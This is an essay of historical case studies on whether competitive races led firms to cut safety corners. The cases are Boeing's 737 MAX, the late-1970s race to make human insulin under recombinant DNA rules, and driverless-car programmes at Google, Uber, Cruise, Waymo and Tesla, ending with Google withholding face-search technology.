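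The result also isn't about safety, since a follower can catch up by hiring more engineers or having better ideas, without skipping tests. The pattern may not hold in other industries either. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether AI firms profit from innovation in the same way. If customers readily switch to the most capable model, followers in AI should have a similar incentive to catch up.

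### How Boeing fell behind Airbus

Boeing and Airbus have dominated the market for large airliners for decades. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 per cent. The most detailed criticism of what Boeing did next is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

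Boeing did not hurry at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees that it was hard to find a good business case for putting new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new small aircraft that might arrive near the end of the decade.

Boeing changed its mind because of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. In spring 2011 American's chief executive reportedly telephoned Boeing's to warn that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 A320-family aircraft, including 130 A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines, a model Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched it the next month as the 737 MAX. An industry analyst estimated at the time that developing a 737 with new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10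 billion for a new aircraft.

Boeing was an incumbent whose old 737 was still selling well, but it was now behind in the contest for a more efficient small airliner. As long as customers would wait, it could keep earning money from the 737 while planning a replacement. American's order showed that they wouldn't, so Boeing had reason to hurry, as incumbents usually do when a rival is about to take their market.

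### From new engines to two crashes

The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but a false reading from just one could trigger MCAS.

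A main goal of the programme was to spare pilots who already flew the 737 from simulator training, which takes time and costs airlines money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The same year, managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training.

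Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not share this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules did not require it to. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from pilots' material.

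On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

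Boeing had also turned down a chance to slow production. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to the programme's general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality. Pierson later testified that when they met, he told the manager the military would stop production over such problems, and the manager replied that the military did not have to make a profit. Boeing kept increasing production. However, the known causes of the crashes lie mainly in the design of MCAS, so pausing production might not have prevented them.

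Boeing had a lot to lose, but this did not make it careful enough. By January 2020 it estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, more than twice the roughly $7 billion it had saved by fitting new engines instead of designing a new aircraft.

### Was the race to blame?

Boeing maintained that the FAA had certified the 737 MAX in line with the regulations, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also told the New York Times in 2019 that a multiyear development process could hardly count as rushed. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted to Congress later that year that the company had made mistakes. The House committee argued that if a model could meet the rules and still crash twice, the rules were flawed.

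Later legal findings were more about deception by individuals. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge. The Department of Justice said at the time that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. After the government accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement, the two sides reached a new settlement, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

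These findings don't rule out pressure from the race, since an employee may mislead a regulator to help a programme meet its goals. The committee's documents contain direct evidence of that pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the head of the programme called it an "excitement generator". To save money in 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics, and it considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on a simulator for engineers. Boeing also tried to avoid simulator training partly because of competition, since an aircraft that needed more training would have been less attractive to airlines choosing between Boeing and Airbus.

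Competition with Airbus explains fairly well why Boeing put new engines on the 737 and played down MCAS. It explains less well why Boeing let MCAS depend on a single sensor, since the aircraft already had a second one and Boeing changed the software to use both after the crashes. A hurried change of engines also did not have to end in disaster. The A320neo was another old aircraft with new engines, and it has had no comparable pair of crashes.

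Boeing's management had similar problems when it was not behind. Its 787 entered service in 2011, more than three years before the competing Airbus A350. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA had supervised Boeing poorly. Several current and former employees told the House committee that financial targets had gradually displaced engineering judgement after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

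A shortage of money is also an unlikely explanation. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. The race gave Boeing a reason to save time, but its managers decided how much to spend on safety. Problems continued after the MAX returned to service. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the safety board blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers properly.

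The FAA could have prevented the pressure on Boeing from endangering passengers. But it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and in a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found four cases in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests on the MAX. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts on at least one other Boeing aircraft.

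If the FAA had required simulator training from the start, Boeing would have had much less to gain by playing down MCAS. If the rule had also applied to Airbus, Boeing would still have been behind Airbus, but neither company could have gained an advantage by skipping the same safety checks.

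## Who was more careful in the race to make human insulin?

In the late 1970s, several teams raced to make human insulin under different safety rules. Federal rules bound university laboratories that took government money, but not private companies. The rules were also much stricter about one way of obtaining the insulin gene than about another. The startup Genentech won using the less restricted method, so its speed alone doesn't show that it was careless.

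At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, which often caused allergic reactions. Eli Lilly was the main American producer. Its head of research, Irving Johnson, later recalled that the company had worried about a shortage since the early 1970s because it depended on glands left over from the meat industry.

### From a voluntary pause to federal rules

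Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them in a test tube. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it as it multiplies and may produce a protein that bacteria don't normally make, such as insulin.

Biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread a harmful gene. The usual host, *E. coli*, has close relatives that live in the human gut, and DNA from animal tissue might bring a hidden virus with it. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already dropped a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria after a colleague objected. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that he knows of no scientist who broke this voluntary moratorium.

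In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued stricter guidelines on 23 June 1976.

According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), the rules ranked laboratories from P1, which needed only ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated facility built for maximum containment. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria and a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries the new gene into the bacterium) that was unlikely to spread. NIH's director had to certify each combination of bacterium and plasmid as safe. Experiments with rat DNA generally needed a P3 laboratory, but those with human DNA in practice needed P4 because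 human genes or viruses seemed most likely to harm people.

The original guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Singer expected that private companies would mostly comply voluntarily. A university scientist had a stronger reason to comply. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had to stop his federally funded recombinant DNA work for five months because a safety agreement was missing from NIH's files, although investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout. Thomas had publicly called the dangers imaginary, so he complied more because of the rules than out of any fear of the bacteria.

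### The uncertified plasmid

To make insulin in bacteria, a team first needed the insulin gene. One way to get it was to copy it from an animal. Pancreas cells make insulin from a working copy of the gene, called messenger RNA, which scientists could turn back into DNA. William Rutter and Howard Goodman's team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used this method to copy the rat gene.

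At first the team waited for permission. Only two suitable plasmids were certified in January 1977, and Rutter later testified that his scientists had held off until they could use a better one. In mid-January an NIH committee approved a plasmid called pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Goodman's laboratory, learned of the approval through two telephone calls. He thought approval was enough and started work.

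Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February. They made no new bacteria with the plasmid but kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. By then they knew they had the rat insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May the team announced its success, saying it had used another plasmid, which NIH had certified on 18 April. The journal *Science* revealed the breach in September, and senators questioned Rutter about it at a hearing in November.

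More came out after the university sued Lilly over insulin patents in 1990. The trial judge concluded that the team had kept DNA from the forbidden experiment and published data from it as if the data came from the certified plasmid. He also found that the team had kept using the DNA for commercial reasons, contrary to what Rutter had told the senators. Goodman had contacted Lilly on 9 March 1977 and met Genentech three days later. In his notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March, he wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

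These findings came from a trial in which Lilly stood to gain by discrediting the university, and Lilly's expert witness was Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard team. On appeal, in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, Judge Lourie (1997) overturned the ruling that the patent based on the rat insulin work was unenforceable because of the breach. He held that breaking NIH's guidelines would not have mattered to a patent examiner, but he accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322 for the published work.

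### A gene built from chemicals

Genentech took another route, building genes from their chemical units without taking any DNA from human cells. Herbert Boyer, a UCSF scientist whose laboratory had designed pBR322, founded the company in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Early in 1977 they hired chemists at the City of Hope medical centre, near Los Angeles, to build the genes.

This was risky because the chemistry was unproven. According to *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995), an earlier artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years to make, and NIH had refused to fund the City of Hope chemists' project. Keiichi Itakura, one of the chemists, cut the time from years to weeks. The team practised on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, and had bacteria making it by August 1977.

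Stern writes that the guidelines did not cover synthetic genes at all. This may be slightly too strong, since Singer's definition of recombinant DNA seems broad enough to include a synthetic gene joined to a plasmid. The somatostatin work caused some trouble in 1977 because Boyer's university laboratory had not completed a safety agreement for it. Rutter attributed this to sloppy paperwork. The precautions for synthetic genes were still far lighter than those for natural human DNA.

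On 24 August 1978 the Genentech team produced human insulin with bacteria, making the hormone's two chains separately and then joining them. Genentech had only twelve employees when it entered the insulin race, according to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, and its own laboratory was in a warehouse in South San Francisco.

### Going abroad for a laboratory

Gilbert's team at Harvard faced more obstacles than the others. The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, banned recombinant DNA research until early 1977 while a citizens' committee considered whether it was safe. By the summer of 1978 the team had bacteria making rat insulin, but copying the human gene required a P4 laboratory, and few existed outside the military. Four of the researchers arranged to spend a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. They had contaminated their material while preparing for the trip, and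 discovered this too late to start again.

UCSF's team also had to leave the country. Lilly, which had agreed in August 1978 to fund its work, arranged for Ullrich to use a Lilly facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. His material became contaminated on the way. By then all three teams had commercial backers:

| | Genentech | UCSF | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backer | Its own investors | Eli Lilly, an incumbent | Biogen, a startup |
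| Source of the human gene | Built from chemicals | Copied from human material | Copied from human material |
| Place of work | California | Lilly facility in France | Porton Down, England |
| Result in 1978 | Human insulin | Contaminated material | Contaminated material |

A startup funded the team that went to a military high-containment laboratory, and the established company funded the team that went where the rules were looser. This is weak evidence about the backers' attitudes, because high-containment (P4) laboratories were hard to get into and each backer used the contacts it had. But it counts against the idea that the established company, rather than the startup, insisted on the strictest precautions.

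### What Eli Lilly did

Lilly's public position on safety was cooperative. The federal guidelines did not bind it, though Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers generally followed them. When Lilly started work on human insulin, no federal guidelines yet covered growing engineered bacteria on a large scale. In *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), Johnson describes the steps the company took to win acceptance for large-scale work and to prove that the product was safe. Johnson was defending his own company's product, but Lilly had good reason to want official approval. It planned to sell the insulin to patients who already relied on the company, and a public scare about engineered bacteria could have turned them against the product.

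Lilly did not slow the race. It signed a contract with Genentech soon after the successful experiment, within weeks of its agreement with UCSF. This let Lilly act on its incentive to preempt rivals without making the discovery itself. Genentech's scientists spent much of 1979 getting the bacteria to produce more insulin, and Lilly then built pilot plants.

Lilly also took the product through safety testing. The first clinical trial began in July 1980 with 17 volunteers at Guy's Hospital in London, according to *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product, Humulin, in 1982. Stern notes that long experience with animal insulin made the process easier.

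Those years of testing are weak evidence that Lilly was more willing than Genentech to wait. The FDA required tests from anyone who wanted to sell a new drug, and Lilly had the factories and experience that Genentech lacked. The two companies had divided the work, with the startup doing the fast part and the incumbent the slow part. If Genentech had kept the product, it would have had to pass the same tests and would probably have taken longer.

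Other incumbents were slower to enter the race. Novo Industry, the world's second-largest insulin maker, hired Biogen to develop human insulin only in 1981. Stern does not suggest that concern about safety caused the delay.

### Rules, method and willingness to take risks

Three explanations for the teams' different speeds are easy to confuse. The first is the rules, which clearly slowed Harvard. Without them, Gilbert's team could have worked on the human gene at Harvard and had time to replace the contaminated material.

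But the rules do not explain all of Harvard's delay. Gilbert had first assigned a graduate student to get bacteria to make insulin, but the student never received a usable insulin gene and left at the end of 1977. A more experienced researcher took over, and the team succeeded with rat insulin within six months. *Science* reported that Harvard had better source material than UCSF, so staffing probably slowed the team in 1977 more than caution did.

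The choice of method also mattered. University scientists preferred to copy natural genes because they wanted to learn how cells control their genes, whereas Genentech needed only the protein. Genentech had also spent a year practicing on somatostatin, solving problems that would otherwise have delayed its insulin work. Stern argues that even if the experiment at Porton Down had succeeded, Harvard would have been much further from a marketable product. Genentech might well have won even if both teams had faced the same rules.

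Method and rules are hard to separate completely, because the rules influenced the choice of method. Boyer had seen breaches of the guidelines disrupt other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He chose synthetic genes partly for that reason. The university teams could also have used synthetic genes, but they would have given up much of the science that interested them.

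Willingness to take safety risks explains the least. The clearest case of rule-breaking was at UCSF, a public university, and it did not help that team make human insulin. Genentech's large risks were scientific and financial. The head of Cetus, an older biotechnology company nearby, predicted in 1977 that engineered insulin was at least five years away. If he had been right, Genentech's investors would have lost their money without anyone being put in more danger.

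### Was the startup less careful?

Given what scientists believed at the time, Genentech's method was safer than copying a human gene. The guidelines were strictest about DNA from human and other primate tissue because it might contain unknown genes or viruses. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence chemists choose. Genentech's bacteria also made the two insulin chains separately, each attached to a bacterial protein, so an escaped bacterium could not have produced working insulin.

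Boyer seems to have chosen the method mainly to avoid delay, and Genentech reduced the danger without slowing down. Counting only delays would therefore make Harvard look more careful than Genentech, even though Harvard had tried hard to avoid its delay.

Cook-Deegan concludes that the supposed biological dangers "have not proven substantial". Scientists found that bacteria also exchange genes in nature, and the case for strict laws weakened. The UCSF team had broken the rules by using the plasmid pBR322, but tests in May 1977 showed that, in weakened bacteria, it was among the safest plasmids available. It was therefore safer than some that the rules allowed.

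Those test results do not make the team careful, because Ullrich did not have them when he began in January. Nor do they make the moratorium foolish, because in 1974 nobody knew how large the danger was, and little would be lost by pausing to find out before dozens of laboratories took up the technique.

If the danger had been real, the exemption for privately funded research would have been a serious gap. In 1978 no federal rule would have stopped a company from copying a human gene in a rented warehouse, while the Harvard team had to travel to a military laboratory in England to do the same experiment.

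## Who slowed down in the race to build driverless cars?

Of the firms that raced to build driverless cars, only Google clearly gave up a product for safety before anyone was hurt. It did so in 2013, when it was far ahead. Later slowdowns mostly followed a crash, a run of dangerous incidents or a regulator's order, even at Waymo, the company that Google's project became.

Very different firms joined the race. Google, which had no car sales to protect, started its project in 2009 with profits from web search, and in 2016 made it a separate company under Alphabet, the parent of both. Uber, founded in 2009, ran a ride-hailing service that a cheaper driverless rival could have destroyed, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called the technology existential for the company. Cruise began as a startup in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 but let it run largely on its own. Tesla,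 a young electric carmaker, sold automation directly to drivers, while older carmakers such as GM and Ford offered it as an extra on existing models.

### Google drops a quick way to market

In 2013 Google was testing AutoPilot, a system that could drive on highways while the person behind the wheel watched the road. The project's leaders saw it as a quick way to get a product on the market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. Google lent the cars to employees and warned them that cameras would show whether they were paying attention. Business Insider reported that anyone who wasn't would lose the feature.

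Some employees ignored the warning. The cameras caught people putting on make-up, and one person fell asleep while the car was going about 55 miles per hour. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said Google ended this part of the project "a couple of days after seeing that" (Trusted Reviews, *Here's the real reason why Google shelved its early self-driving car projects*). People watched the system less as it drove better, and a driver who had stopped watching could not take over quickly in an emergency.

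Google gave up a lot by stopping. Tesla began selling a similar system, also called Autopilot, in October 2015. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute that insurers fund. Google sold no cars, so it wasn't stopping to protect an older product. CleanTechnica (2017) mentions liability as a second reason for the decision, but stopping for that reason still counts as slowing for safety.

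A commercial motive is harder to rule out. A car that needs no driver could earn far more than a system that helps drivers on highways, so Google may have already preferred to build one before the employee fell asleep. Krafcik joined the project only in 2015, and when he showed the videos to reporters in 2017, he was promoting driverless cars over rivals' partly automated ones. Still, Google had a working product and stopped developing it before any accident forced it to.

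### What the carmakers did with the same idea

Ford noticed the same problem. Raj Nair, its head of product development, said in early 2017 that even trained engineers stopped paying attention in test cars. Ford planned to skip systems that let drivers look away but require them to take over when asked. It later sold BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways but requires them to keep watching the road.

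GM announced its own system, Super Cruise, in 2014 and planned to sell it in 2016. It arrived a year late, with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and software that worked only on highways GM had mapped. GM may have delayed it for safety or because it wasn't ready.

Tesla took fewer precautions. Its early Autopilot checked whether drivers had a hand on the wheel but not whether they were watching the road, and drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died when his car hit a lorry in Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had relied on the system too heavily and that its design had allowed this. Tesla strengthened the warnings but kept selling Autopilot.

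In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, almost all it had sold in the United States, to add more alerts. The Drive describes the recall as the end of a years-long fight with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, over lax monitoring of drivers. The recall was a software update that made the cars safer, and it did not slow Tesla down because sales continued.

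The older carmakers were more careful than Tesla with partly automated cars, as one would expect of firms with more reputation to lose. But they still sold such cars, and only Google abandoned the technology.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, with a human operator on board to watch it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone. The car approached at 45 miles per hour and was still doing 39 when it hit Herzberg.

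Uber had weakened several of the protections that might have prevented the crash:

- **Braking.** Uber designed its system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had said that this reduced the risk of erratic driving.
- **Volvo's own safety systems.** The car came with collision warnings and automatic emergency brakes, but Uber switched them off while its own system was driving.
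- **Staffing.** Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while GM's Cruise used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. The same staff could then run up to twice as many cars.
- **Management.** Uber's driverless-car unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed, and blamed both on the company's "inadequate safety culture." It also faulted Arizona's oversight and the decision of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

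Uber had plenty of warning before Herzberg's death. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The news site The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, had emailed colleagues days before she died, saying that the cars were routinely in accidents and urging Uber to run far fewer of them. State officials could not have acted on this record because they had collected no safety information from the companies testing in the state.

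Uber suspended its tests everywhere after the crash, before Arizona's governor banned it from testing in the state. It returned to public roads nine months later, in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and Volvo's safety systems switched on. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. So the pause led to real improvements, though Uber could have made most of them earlier. Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020, mainly to reduce its losses.

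### Cruise loses its permit

In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet there at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Quartz). She survived with serious injuries.

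Human error started the accident, but the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October over what the company did afterwards. The Drive reports that Cruise at first withheld evidence of the dragging, and the DMV acted partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

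A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that executives had meant to let officials discover the dragging for themselves in a video, but a poor internet connection sometimes kept it from playing properly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the executives had set out to deceive anyone. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

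The following month GM stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxis (driverless taxis), after spending more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the cost, the time needed to expand and growing competition rather than safety, though the accident had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road and helped Waymo pull ahead. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 for similar commercial reasons. Like the drug makers in Guedj and Scharfstein's study, these companies had other products and could abandon an unpromising one, but they did not do so out of concern about harm.

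Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than fines did. Federal and state authorities fined it about $2 million in all, a tiny amount for a company that investors had valued at $30 billion in 2021.

### Waymo's freeway pauses

By late 2026 Waymo ran driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and had a strong safety record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in comparable driving (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo's taxis had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

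The IIHS study independently found a similar result, though it used Waymo's mileage figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind drivers would normally report to the police.

Waymo began taking paying riders on freeways in late 2025, which considerably shortened some trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. It suspended freeway rides in May 2026 to improve its software after its cars had driven into construction zones, as it confirmed in Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The company recalled the software in June and resumed freeway rides in July.

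The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, or about once every five days, and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes.

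On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, a step that *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) calls voluntary. It kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, with more than half a million rides a week there.

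Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which together covered all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no fix beyond keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that failed to follow hand signals from police, a fault Waymo had already corrected after a collision. NHTSA was also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

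### Tesla's missing mileage

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first the service covered a small area, took only invited riders, and had an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began taking the employees out of some cars. Tesla took the precaution of starting small before any accident, but it had little choice, because its system still needed supervision. Elon Musk had predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The years of delay that followed don't count as slowing for safety, because the technology was not ready.

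Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether its robotaxis are safer than Waymo's. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and in July 2026 Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator that published its driverless mileage. In an older comparison, the IIHS researchers counted 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Waymo and 50 for Cruise, but they could not work out which company crashed more often per mile because they lacked Cruise's mileage.

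### Slowing before and after an accident

A pause after an accident reveals less about a firm's caution than one before it. Suppose a month of testing is worth $10 million to a firm and a serious accident would cost it $500 million. If its managers put the chance of an accident at 1 per cent a month, they expect to lose $5 million and keep testing. If an accident then persuades them that the chance is 3 per cent, they expect to lose $15 million and stop, even though they care no more about safety than before.

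| Slowdown | What prompted it | Chosen in advance, after an accident or ordered? |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops AutoPilot, 2013 | Videos of inattentive drivers | Chosen in advance |
| Uber suspends testing, March 2018 | A pedestrian's death | After an accident; Arizona's order followed |
| Cruise stops driverless rides, October 2023 | An injury, and what Cruise told officials about it | Ordered in California, then chosen elsewhere |
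| GM ends Cruise's robotaxi work, December 2024 | Cost and competition | Chosen, but not for safety |
| Tesla opens a small supervised service, June 2025 | No single event | Chosen in advance, but perhaps unavoidable |
| Waymo leaves freeways, May 2026 | Cars in construction zones | Chosen after dangerous incidents |
| Waymo leaves freeways, November 2026 | More cars in closed lanes | Ordered in California, then chosen elsewhere |

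Even Waymo's May 2026 pause may not have been entirely voluntary. The DMV later referred to restrictions that followed the incidents of 18 May, but it is unclear whether the DMV imposed them or Waymo adopted them on its own.

Many of these firms had near misses before they slowed down, but some took more warning than others to stop. Google stopped after seeing employees doze and put on make-up at the wheel. Uber kept testing through 37 incidents while cutting its staffing. In autumn 2026 Waymo kept its freeway service open through at least eight closed-lane incidents, although it may have recognised some of them only when it reviewed its records for the recall.

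### Ownership, money, position or culture?

Having an established owner doesn't explain much about which companies slowed down. Waymo and Cruise both belonged to rich, established companies, but Cruise still expanded faster than it could manage safely. GM, which owned Cruise, took far more care with Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, than Cruise did with robotaxis. Who makes the daily decisions may matter more than who owns the company, and at Cruise the startup's own management made most of them.

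Lack of money is an unlikely explanation too. Uber had raised billions of dollars before the Tempe crash and quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family, so it was not judgment-proof. GM and other wealthy investors backed Cruise. Tesla had less money when it launched Autopilot in 2015, but by the time of its dispute with NHTSA it was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Of the possible explanations, a company's position in the race best fits the early cases. In 2013 Google had no close competitor in driverless cars and could drop a product without losing its lead. Uber started years later and believed that its business depended on catching up, which made it the kind of capable and desperate follower that Stafford and colleagues expect to take safety risks. Cruise was also trying to catch up with Waymo when it expanded in San Francisco.

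But Waymo still led in 2026, when it kept offering freeway rides until California intervened. One difference is that Google had no paying customers in 2013. By 2026 Waymo had promised riders quick trips to the airport and investors rapid growth, so a pause was more expensive and more embarrassing. Being ahead makes it easier to stop a project still in development, but perhaps not a service that people already use.

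Culture may explain behavior that a firm's position cannot, particularly at Uber. Uber had recruited researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and engineers from Google's own project, so inexperience was not the problem. However, investigators usually look closely at a firm's culture only after an accident, and then find a culture that seems to explain the accident. Miller's email is better evidence because he wrote it before the crash. Culture can also change quickly, as it seems to have done at Uber after 2018.

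Google was the richest firm, the furthest ahead and the least dependent on cars. Any of these could have made its decision easier, and there are too few firms to tell which mattered. Google is also the only clear case of a firm slowing down in advance, though other companies may have dropped dangerous projects without making it public.

Luck also affected the record. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or to reduce the impact. If the operator had looked up a few seconds earlier, Uber might have gone on testing with one person in each car, and the public might never have learned how it ran its tests.

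## What happens when large firms hold a technology back?

Two years after Google gave up AutoPilot, Tesla began selling a similar system. This has happened repeatedly in AI. A large company builds something and decides it is too risky to release, and a newer company releases its own version. The delay has ranged from about six years for software that identifies strangers from a photograph to none for software that copies voices.

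### Google's face search

On 31 May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference that Google had built face-recognition technology "and we withheld it". He said that people could use it in a "very bad way" and that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes these remarks sceptically. Two months earlier, the Google engineer Hartmut Neven had said in CNN's *Google making app that would identify peoples faces* that Google would release face recognition once it had "acceptable privacy models in place". That December Google added an optional face-recognition tool for tagging friends to its social network, so it held back the ability to look up a stranger.

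Google gave privacy as its reason, but it had also just been through a scandal. In February 2010 it launched Buzz, a social network that published lists of the people its users emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* connects the decision to that scandal, after which Schmidt promised that Google would plan and review anything to do with faces very carefully. Google was under pressure from Congress when it banned face-recognition apps from its Glass headset in June 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps* (2013). The technology was also less accurate then. In American government tests, the best software failed to find a matching face in about 5 per cent of searches in 2010 and 0.2 per cent in 2018.

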